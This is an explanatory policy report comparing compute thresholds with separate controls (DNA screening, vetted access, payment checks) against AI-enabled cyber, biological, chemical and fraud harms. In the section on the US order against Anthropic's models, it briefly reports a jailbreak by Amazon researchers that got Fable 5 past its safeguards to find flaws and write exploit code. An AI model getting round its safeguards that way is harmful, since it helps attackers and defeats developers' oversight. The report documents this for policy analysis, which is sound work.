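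For cyberattacks, the researchers could fill in the formula roughly. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). The formula gives about $68 billion of additional harm a year if a developer gives the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026. To bring this below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce dangerous access to about 1.5% of the public level. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. They also count no benefit to defenders, although nearly three quarters of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they believe defensive AI is most mature.

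The proposed minimum threshold applies when a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in at least some attempts, with enough repetitions to rule out a fluke. It does not depend on the dollar figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while models released a few months earlier never did. OpenAI's policy treated GPT-5.5 as high-risk, but Anthropic's policy at the time had no cyber threshold. A shared standard would have triggered stronger safeguards at both companies.

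The test also depends on compute, because it allows the model 100 million tokens per attempt. A model that fails with this budget might succeed with a larger one, so Anterola and colleagues insist on fixing the number in advance. For a model of V4-Pro's size, processing 100 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of its training compute.

The researchers could not set a threshold for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each, as in the forger's chain described earlier. AI has so far helped most with information, but other stages still hold attackers back because they require physical work and practical skill. Large gains on knowledge tests may therefore add little to the chance of a successful attack, though the researchers warn that automated laboratories and specialised biological tools are weakening those barriers.

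The main obstacle is that experts can estimate each stage of a biological attack but have no outcomes to check their estimates against. Cybercrime estimates can be checked against victim surveys, breach reports and records of software flaws, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often the whole chain of steps succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. The available tests don't fill this gap. Models already score near the maximum on some knowledge tests, and Anthropic's trials of whether a model helps people plan the whole process are small and hard for outsiders to repeat. In those trials, participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it, just under the company's warning level of 2. Without a margin of error, readers cannot tell whether the model is above or below that level.

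Anterola and colleagues say a biological threshold would require evidence that a model gives attackers statistically significant help at the stages that now stop them, as estimated by a broad panel of experts. Until someone collects that evidence, companies have to act on precaution. OpenAI did so with GPT-5, treating it as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was. This is a problem for the compute filter because Heim and Koessler justify early precautions partly by arguing that they can be lifted later based on test results. If no biological test is good enough to justify lifting them, precautions that began with a compute count may become permanent.

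### Dangerous models below the line

If the filter selects a harmless model, the developer pays for unnecessary tests, but if it misses a dangerous one, no tests take place and the authority may learn of the danger only when someone misuses the model. Even if compute predicts capability well on average, the filter's value against each kind of misuse therefore depends on how many dangerous models fall below the compute threshold. A relationship found among large general models is not evidence of how many small specialised ones the filter would miss.

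Heim and Koessler discuss three places to set a compute threshold. In 2024, the US threshold was above all known models, so it focused on unfamiliar capabilities. The EU threshold was among the most advanced models of the time. A threshold below those models would give a larger margin of safety but cover many models that later prove harmless. Wherever the threshold is set, more efficient training and longer inference could bring more dangerous models below it.

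Tests of company size or spending are often added to compute thresholds, but they mainly protect small companies. SB 1047's cost condition would have narrowed the filter. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so a training run could have exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold without costing enough for the bill to apply. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would have raised the effective limit to about 2.8 × 10²⁶ after the first doubling. Under SB 53's revenue test, a well-funded new company with few customers could train a very capable model and avoid the heaviest duties.

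Some versions of SB 1047 also covered any model as capable as those above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge". A developer might have to run the expensive capability tests to find out whether the law required them.

The EU's power to designate models is more flexible because it could cover a small model whose training data or abilities cause concern without covering other small models. But officials must first know that the model exists and have a reason to suspect it. Some of the criteria, such as the number of users, also become measurable only after release, when it may be too late to control an open-weight model. Heim and Koessler also find it unclear what counts as capabilities or impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, so developers cannot easily tell in advance whether the rules will apply to them.

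Courts could use compute without a fixed threshold. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a judge might treat a large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen serious harm. Such liability might make developers more careful, but courts usually get involved only after the harm has occurred.

The most direct way to address the problem would be to set several compute thresholds, with a lower one in each field where smaller models are dangerous. Each threshold would need evidence that danger rises with compute in that field, a definition that developers could not easily avoid, and enough evaluators for the models it covers. The case for a lower threshold is most obvious in biology, but the authority might then have to supervise many university laboratories and small companies without a test that could clear their models.

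## The case for separate controls on each kind of harm

Advocates of separate controls argue that compute is a poor guide to danger and that governments have better places to intervene. They would rely mainly on suppliers refusing to provide the scarcest thing needed for each kind of harm. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus without knowing whether AI helped the customer design it.

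### Hooker's objections to counting compute

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds while leading the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Hooker first argues that the link between compute and capability is unstable. Developers can get a better model from the same compute by removing duplicate or poor text from the training data, or by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A new architecture, the basic design of the network, can change the relationship altogether, as the transformer did for language models after 2017. On a public leaderboard of open models that Hooker tracked, the average of the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77%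 in about two years. Some small models overtook far larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

These comparisons are based on parameter counts, whereas the laws are based on operation counts. By the usual formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as many tokens takes as much training compute as a 176-billion-parameter one. The leaderboard therefore shows that small models have improved quickly, but not how much of the improvement came without extra compute.

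Hooker also argues that to justify a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, legislators would need to know which dangerous abilities appear at that scale, and she found no such justification in any of the policies. Scaling laws, the equations that relate compute to performance, predict a model's loss much more reliably than its performance on particular tasks, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Hooker notes an exception for coding ability, which has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. A threshold might therefore be easier to justify for cyberattacks than for other harms, although an attack involves more than writing code.

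She also argues that FLOP counts are too easy to dispute or manipulate. The 2024 rules did not explain how to count FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If a regulator used all its parameters instead of only the active ones, the estimate would rise from 9.4 × 10²⁴ to about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although the chips never performed the extra operations. The right count is harder to settle when a company links several models, each below the threshold, into one product, or when several developers refine the same open-weight model in turn and perhaps none of them knows the total. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since answered some of these questions, so the objection is now weaker in Europe.

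Finally, risk depends on much more than scale. Two models with the same training compute may pose very different dangers if only one developer trained its model to refuse harmful requests. Users can also extend a model's abilities by connecting it to a search engine or giving it long technical documents. The American threshold for biological models shows how poorly training compute can track danger. According to Hooker, the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but did not appear much riskier than its predecessors. Galactica-120B could work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as a biological model.

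Hooker would keep compute as one part of an index of risk and have regulators audit the top 5 to 10% of models released each year. The European Union defines its poverty line in a similar way, at 60% of median income, so that it moves as incomes change. A relative cutoff would keep the number of audits manageable, whereas *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the EU's fixed compute threshold by the end of 2028. But a percentile only ranks models against each other, so if half of one year's models were dangerous, auditors would miss most of them.

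Hooker asks governments to say which risks concern them and to choose tests accordingly. This advice supports treating each harm separately, but her essay does not show that controls outside the model would work better.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents a shorter version of the argument to policymakers. It compares counting compute to judging electrical danger by wattage, which ignores whether the power runs through a refrigerator or a live wire. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because it develops models that such rules could cover. It also makes multilingual models, which the primer warns thresholds would burden, and some of the small models it cites as beating larger ones are its own. The evidence may still be sound, but the primer draws heavily on Hooker's essay and does not independently confirm it. Cohere accepts that compute thresholds have some merit and recommends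 other measures to complement them.

### Checks on DNA, materials and biological tools

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls DNA screening a "critical chokepoint" because a design on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into biological material. The DNA supplier compares each order with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is, where they work and why they want the material. Sellers of sensitive biological materials and specialised equipment can make similar identity checks, and governments could license the automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

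Proponents of these physical checks say their main advantage is that they work whether models are open or closed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, but they still have to obtain the material. The checks also don't depend on how much compute the model took to train or which country it came from. They are fairly selective, since few AI users ever order DNA, and timely, since the supplier can refuse an order before shipping it.

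The legal backing for screening is weaker. The Forum describes screening as voluntary and notes that some suppliers do not screen. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework was meant to make federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that do, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

Partial coverage matters because a refused customer can try another supplier. In a hypothetical market where 95% of suppliers screen perfectly and the rest don't screen at all, a buyer who places 20 orders with randomly chosen suppliers has a 64% chance of reaching at least one that doesn't screen. The chance would be much lower if the first supplier to refuse alerted the others and the police. Screening therefore needs nearly every supplier to take part and a way to share refusals, as well as up-to-date databases. Identity checks can also fail if the buyer uses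 stolen credentials or a shell company.

Physical checks are also not wholly independent of AI. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes a study of whether such tools could help people get dangerous sequences past screening. Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation restricted access to some of the study's data and tools because this material might help someone evade screening.

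Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), propose a further control on the biological AI tools themselves. They sort the tools into four risk levels and would allow open release only for those in the lowest. Users of the others would have to show that they are legitimate researchers. The checks could be lighter when people use a tool through an online service, because the developer keeps the parameters and can monitor use.

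Google DeepMind already has two tiers of access for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the parameters. The NTI framework is voluntary, so it relies on developers to assess their own tools and on funders to reward those who comply. It would do little about tools that are already public.

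### A head start against cyberattacks

Cyberattacks don't depend on physical materials that a supplier could refuse to sell. The usual alternative is to give defenders a head start. A developer first offers its most capable model only to organisations it has vetted, such as software companies and operators of critical infrastructure. They use it to find flaws in their own systems, write patches and get users to install them before attackers have a comparable model. A head start of several weeks does little to protect a hospital that takes months to install updates.

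Vetted access began as a voluntary measure. Anthropic first limited its Mythos model to a group of partners so that they could secure important software, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to making this the long-term default. Duties to install patches are uneven, since a 2021 US directive set deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers already exploit but did not bind private companies.

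### The order against Anthropic's models

The same month, the US government used export-control law to restrict access to two finished models that Anthropic had just launched, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is a version for the public with added safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

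On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that Amazon had found. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026),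 Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed revealed only minor, previously known flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

Two weeks later Lutnick let a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of partners at around 100. By the time he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained another filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to techpartner.news's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable,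 Mythos AI models*.

The order took effect within hours. No rule on training could have done that, because the model was already finished. The order worked so quickly only because Anthropic still controlled access. If it had published the parameters, foreign users could have kept their copies.

The order did very badly on selectivity. According to Anthropic, it recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. For two weeks it also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that defend critical infrastructure. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. The order may have given the government a head start in protecting those systems, but it took that advantage away from other defenders. It is unclear whether the order met the test of need. If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, attackers had a ready substitute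 for what the jailbreak offered, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim.

The legal process was equally crude. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis for the order. The act allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Officials had often done this for chip sales to China, but never on such a scale. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so other developers could not tell what would lead to a similar order against them. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with clear and transparent procedures.

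Controls on access can also conflict with controls on compute. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, criticised it for favouring sales of advanced chips to China while denying American models to Britain.

### Payments, platforms and government customers

A scammer has to reach victims, win their trust and collect their money. AI makes the messages cheaper to produce, but the money usually still has to pass through an account. Banks can verify who opens accounts, delay suspicious transfers and warn the sender. Social media companies can check the identity of advertisers and remove fake profiles.

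Governments have already put some of these checks into law. In October 2024 Britain began requiring payment firms to reimburse most people tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 a case. The sending and receiving firms normally share the cost, so the bank that holds the scammer's account also has a reason to check its customers. A year later, banks in the euro area had to begin checking whether a recipient's name matches the account before a transfer. Duties on platforms vary more from country to country. These measures work best when banks and platforms share information quickly, because a scammer can move money through several accounts within minutes. The checks also delay some honest payments.

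Surveillance is harder to control this way because the customer may be the government. Kahn reports that Anthropic tried to exclude mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons from its contract with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose". In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A supplier's terms restrict a government only while it can't switch to another supplier. Otherwise, citizens depend on laws that limit what officials may do and on courts willing to enforce them.

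The controls differ most in how well they survive the release of an open-weight model:

| Harm | Control | Who applies it | Effective against users of open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Checks on DNA, materials and equipment | Suppliers | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Managed access to biological AI tools | Developers and hosting platforms | No |
| Cyberattacks | Vetted or early access | Developers, sometimes under government orders | No |
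| Cyberattacks | Faster patching | Software makers and their customers | Yes, for flaws they have fixed |
| Fraud | Identity and payment checks | Banks and platforms | Yes |
| Surveillance | Contract terms | Developers | No |
| Surveillance | Legal limits on officials | Legislatures and courts | Yes |

### Gaps between the controls

Critics of separate controls point to cyberattacks, which have no equivalent of the DNA supplier. They argue that vetted access loses its value once anyone publishes a comparable open-weight model, and that many organisations will still have unpatched systems. Advocates can answer that giving defenders a head start has lasting benefits, because no model can exploit a flaw that has already been fixed. They can also propose a stricter standard for publishing parameters than for online access, since a developer can withdraw online access but not published parameters.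 But regulators would then have to test models before release and decide which ones to test, and supporters of a first filter would use compute to make that decision.

Separate controls leave more gaps than a single limit on training, but each failure affects fewer kinds of misuse. Every control needs its own rules, specialists and international agreements, and an offender will look for the weakest supplier, bank or country. Still, a DNA supplier that fails to screen leaves bank checks unaffected. If someone evades a limit on training and publishes a capable model, offenders of every kind can use it.

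Separate controls can stop some threats that nobody has foreseen. A bank, for example, can block a suspicious payment without understanding the scam behind it. DNA screening is less flexible because it relies on databases of known dangers. A wholly new route to harm might avoid every existing check, whereas a limit on training may cover it even if nobody has identified it.

Compute could help to narrow that gap. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register large training runs imposes little burden and shows the government who is working at the frontier. Until public agencies can evaluate models well, compute and cost may be the only workable substitutes. Heim and Koessler likewise call compute thresholds "one tool among many". Hooker would also keep compute in her index, so the remaining dispute is largely over how much attention it deserves.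 She points out that governments are very short of technical staff, and an expert examining a large but harmless model cannot examine a smaller, more dangerous one.

Some separate controls also depend on compute being scarce. Carter and Butchello note that a developer can limit access to a biological tool by publishing its code and training data but not its parameters. This works only while training is too expensive for most people, because anyone with enough skill and compute could recreate the model.

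## How far compute limits biological and chemical misuse

AI could contribute to a biological weapon in two main ways. A general language model could advise someone with little scientific training, or a biological AI model could help a skilled scientist design something new. The leading general models take about a hundred times as much training compute as the largest biological ones, so a limit on training compute would affect the two very differently. Either way, the person would still have to complete a long series of physical tasks.

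### Where a biological attack is hardest

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that researchers should study the whole harm chain, because a test of what a model knows about biology covers only the beginning of it. In general terms, the stages and their main obstacles are:

| Stage | What is usually scarce | What an AI model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Expertise to tell good information from bad | Explanations and advice |
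| Acquiring materials | Money, legitimate access and willing suppliers | Little beyond advice |
| Laboratory work | Practical skill, an equipped laboratory and time for failed attempts | Troubleshooting, and new designs for skilled users |
| Production | Staff, equipment and organisation | Advice, and some automation |
| Release | Specialised knowledge and time for testing | Advice |

Much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't easily write it down. Peppin and colleagues quote veterans of the Soviet weapons programme on how hard the work was even with a state's money and support. They also cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have both the skills and the access to materials.

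Halstead writes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI. The price of synthetic genes fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016, so one material barrier was weakening well before current AI models existed. A limit on compute would not change any of this. It could only prevent AI from adding to the number of capable people or to what they can do.

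Most early studies of AI and biological weapons looked only at planning. In one by the research organisation RAND, 45 participants drew up plans for an attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The plans from the groups with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant gain. An earlier study had warned that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Peppin and colleagues reviewed this work and found no study that connected better information with success at later stages.

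They conclude that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but warn against dismissing future ones. Several authors worked at Cohere, and one was Sara Hooker, the critic of compute thresholds. Their evidence ends in 2024. But they were right that nobody had tested the physical stages properly, and a large trial has since tested one of those stages.

### A laboratory trial with novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' filters for dangerous biology were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped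 laboratory.

Participants worked on five tasks that stood in for the laboratory stage of making a virus, using safe materials. Each person received a goal but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Success meant completing a core sequence of three tasks.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models lowered the success rate. So few people succeeded in either group that the result is also weak evidence that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Given the actual rate in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting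 a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit from using models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access would multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success. For the three-task core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 8.7%. This multiplier is no higher than the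 one for a single task, so the estimates don't show small gains at several stages multiplying into a large one, though that is possible in principle.

Participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, though this comparison is also imprecise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models came to see them as less useful, while those without access increasingly believed they were missing out.

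The trial left out parts of a real attempt, which made the work easier. Participants did not obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they also worked alone, could use the models only during sessions and had just four hours of training in how to use them. A determined person could spend much longer. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' association, helped pay for the study. Hong and colleagues say the Forum was consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

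### What the trial leaves open about newer models

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Models have improved since. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, combines several tests of biological ability into one index, which rises clearly across successive generations of models. In April 2026, SecureBio also tested an unreleased model with its biological filters off. The model beat every human expert score on written tests of expert knowledge. SecureBio reports that the model's results were strong but less conclusive on longer tasks that required it to use software.

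Developers have become more cautious over the same period. In 2024 OpenAI judged that its o1 models posed limited risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but could not replace the hands-on skill that non-experts lack. By 2025 it was treating GPT-5 as highly capable in biology as a precaution, and Claude Opus 4.5 came just below Anthropic's warning level in the planning trials described earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the developers of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro all reported testing for dangerous biological abilities before release. These tests still mainly measure what a model knows or can do on a computer. The models in the laboratory trial came from a generation that already outperformed experts on such tests, yet they helped novices only slightly, if at all.

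How much newer models would help depends on why the novices failed. When participants were assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong suppliers. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might show a much larger benefit. But if participants failed mainly because they lacked hands-on practice, better advice would help less. The trial found signs of both problems but does not show which would matter more with a 2026 model.

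### Advice takes very little compute

The heaviest user in the trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which needs about 98 billion FLOP per token, that is roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 chip at 40% utilisation could do this in about six minutes. If all 77 people had used as many tokens, the chip would have needed less than eight hours. Training V4-Pro took nearly 70 million times as much compute as answering the heaviest user's questions. Long conversations can take several times more compute, because the model may process the earlier text again with each new question, but the total would still be tiny.

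A training cap could therefore be needed only for models that do not yet exist. It would matter if a future model could get novices through the stages that now stop them, and if nothing already available could do the same. The 2025 trial provides little evidence that today's models bring users close to that point, but it can't rule out that the next generation will.

A training threshold does well on selectivity and timeliness, but its value against biological and chemical misuse depends on the safeguards developers add. Epoch AI found that 95% of the frontier language models in its database had some safeguard, usually a filter on what users ask and what the model answers. A filter can respond to the content of a request, but users of open-weight models can remove it.

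Limits on inference compute would be almost useless against biological and chemical misuse. A novice seeking help with a weapon would use no more compute than a student studying for an exam, so a cloud company that counted only chip-hours could not tell them apart. The company would have to monitor the content of conversations to find the novice, which raises much greater privacy problems.

### How large biological AI models are

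Biological AI models are mostly tools for people with scientific training. Some predict the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation, while others propose new molecules. These models are used to develop drugs and vaccines, but some could also help a skilled person make a pathogen more dangerous. Halstead therefore distinguishes them from chatbots, whose main risk is spreading existing knowledge. He adds that most biological models pose limited risks.

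The database behind Epoch AI's study contains 1,196 models for biology, including frontier language models, nearly all released since September 2024. Only a small share have published figures for training compute. These range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, so the largest used about ten million times as much as the smallest. They compare with the lines discussed earlier as follows:

| Line | Biological AI models above it |
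|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, the revoked American line for biological models | A few; Halstead named three in 2024 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty | The largest known models are at about this level |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold | None; the largest are about a tenth of this size |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold | None; the largest are about a hundredth of this size |

Halstead names xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica as the three models above 10²³ operations, but thinks the American order might apply to only one model. The count depends partly on how one reads the word "primarily" in the order. In Europe, even a much larger model would not be covered on the basis of compute alone, because the relevant part of the AI Act covers only general-purpose models. Halstead considers a model that performs many biological tasks still too narrow to qualify, but thinks one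 that combined a chatbot with advanced biological abilities probably would.

Training compute for biological models could reach the existing thresholds. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that compute for the largest protein language models, which learn from biological sequences much as chatbots learn from text, had grown by about 3.7 times a year since 2021. Compute for the largest specialised models, such as those that predict protein structure, had grown by about 2.2 times a year. Starting from a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, growth of 3.7 times a year would reach 10²⁵ in about 21 months and 10²⁶ in about three and a half years.

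That projection is uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for the growth rate of protein language models' compute runs from 2.0 to 6.0, so these models could reach 10²⁵ in anywhere from 15 months to more than three years. The analysis used 18 of these models and 17 specialised ones, and the growth rates changed considerably when Epoch changed the number of models it counted as frontier. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes rapid growth in compute from 2017 to 2021 and a slowdown afterwards. Biological models could therefore take years to cross a general threshold, and a dangerous one might not be among the largest.

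### Data may run out before compute

More compute helps developers who have enough good data to train on. Developers of language models could collect huge amounts of text from the internet, but data on what biological molecules do often has to come from experiments, which are slow and expensive, and companies keep many of the results private. Peppin and colleagues therefore expect biological models to progress more slowly and less regularly than other kinds of AI. Epoch AI also judges that the availability and quality of data limit these models more than compute does, and suspects that compute matters even less for the abilities relevant to misuse.

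A model's capabilities can depend heavily on the choice of training data. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left potentially dangerous sequences out of the training data for its open version. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), reports that this had little effect on the model's general performance but made it much worse at a virus-related prediction task than a small version trained on unfiltered data (Rivera, 2025). A regulator who knew only the training compute would have missed this difference.

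If data are scarcer than compute, governments could try to control the data. Rivera suggests tiers of access for the most sensitive collections, modelled on All of Us, an American health research programme. Its researchers must complete training and accept a code of conduct, and their institutions take responsibility for what they do. He would limit such rules to a few datasets, since vaccine developers need some of the same information that could help an attacker. Access controls also can't protect data that are already public. Developers can filter sensitive data out of a model's training set, but others can easily undo this if the model's parameters are published. Evo, a model of genomes, was trained without certain viruses, but shortly after its release others trained it further on viruses of that kind.

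Data may not always limit developers more than compute does. If automated laboratories made experiments much cheaper, developers might have enough measurements to use far more compute, and a compute threshold would become more informative. Epoch's conclusion is a good reason to doubt that compute is the bottleneck today, but it is an expert judgement about a field in which most models have no compute estimate.

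### Whether compute can identify the dangerous models

Rivera argues that the most dangerous biological models aren't reliably the largest, which would make a compute threshold less useful. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, took 1.38 × 10²³ FLOP to train and exceeded the American threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that do not exist in nature, took 2.14 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 650 times less. It fell below the threshold, although Rivera thinks designing new proteins has the greater potential for harm.

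RFdiffusion's training compute is also well below the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty begins to require reports. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 could perform all the operations used to train RFdiffusion in about six days. No plausible limit on large clusters would prevent a run of that size.

Small models can also outperform much bigger ones at specific tasks. A simple model called GEMME ranked tenth of 72 on a public set of tests for predicting the effects of mutations, ahead of some large protein language models. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on particular tasks, and that the large models have trouble with cases very different from their training data. An attacker with a single aim might therefore not need the largest model.

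Halstead is more cautious than Rivera and treats the value of compute as an open question, which is closer to what the evidence supports. Comparing two models built for different purposes cannot show whether compute predicts danger among models built for the same purpose, and Rivera's ranking of their dangers is a judgement that nobody has tested experimentally. Compute might still be informative within one family of models. But a law that sets a single compute threshold for all biological models, like the American order, works only if compute predicts danger across very different kinds of model.

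Fine-tuning makes a model's training compute harder to interpret. About one in five models in the Epoch AI database were made by further training an existing model, and 58 of these were built on the ESM-2 family of protein models. Counting only the additional training would greatly understate the compute used to make such a model. This could be an argument for applying a compute threshold to the few large models that others build on, which would leave far fewer developers to supervise. The threshold would have to apply to new models, since anyone can already download ESM-2.

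After the threshold selects a model, someone still has to test it. Evaluators can test a chatbot by checking whether it gives novices information that experts already have. To test a design model fully, they might have to let it produce a new and dangerous design and then make the result in a laboratory. Halstead considers this too risky and expensive. He proposes that governments first review published research for signs of dangerous abilities, without sharing the results publicly. Rivera prefers thresholds based on capability, with tests that use harmless substitutes, but admits that few such tests exist for biological models. A compute threshold may therefore select the wrong models, and evaluators have no agreed test for the ones it selects.

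### Who would have to comply

A much lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, but also many more harmless ones. Universities produce most of the biological models in the Epoch AI database, although companies produce more of the best-known ones. A threshold near 10²⁰ FLOP would affect a large number of scientists working on medicines, crops and basic research, many of whom have no legal staff. Among models with information about their developers, 29% involved organisations from more than one country. Halstead also worries that developers could move to countries without such rules.

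These developers now do little to prevent misuse. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of models outside the frontier language models. Many of the others could do little harm, and some developers may have taken precautions without describing them in a paper. Still, the figure shows that voluntary practice provides hardly any protection if a dangerous model appears. Online access with identity checks would help, but Rivera says that academic groups often can't afford to run such a service and that it makes the models harder for other scientists to improve.

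A compute threshold could in theory alert an authority in time, but the authority would receive many reports about harmless work and have no quick way to identify the harmful projects. Most researchers in the field also expect to publish their models, so the time between training and release may be short. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA come later but apply to everyone who needs the material, whatever the size of the model used to design it.

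The two kinds of AI assistance are also starting to merge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, are making biological models easier for less skilled people to use and adapt. A compute threshold on general models therefore has some indirect influence over small biological ones, because it could require developers to test how well their agents operate such tools and to block dangerous uses. It would have no effect on experts who can run the tools themselves.

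### Chemical weapons

A chemical attack passes through the same broad stages as a biological one, and AI could assist in similar ways. A general model could advise a novice, and a model that designs small molecules for drug research could help a chemist look for harmful ones. Such models are common, and small-molecule design and protein engineering together account for nearly half of the Epoch AI database.

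Chemical misuse differs from biological misuse mainly because a chemical does not reproduce. A pathogen can spread from a small release, but the harm from a chemical depends heavily on how much of it the attacker makes and releases. The bottlenecks are therefore likely to be materials, equipment and safe production, which better information does less to overcome. Governments already have controls at these points. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare certain chemicals and accept inspections of the plants that handle them, and many countries license the sale of important ingredients.

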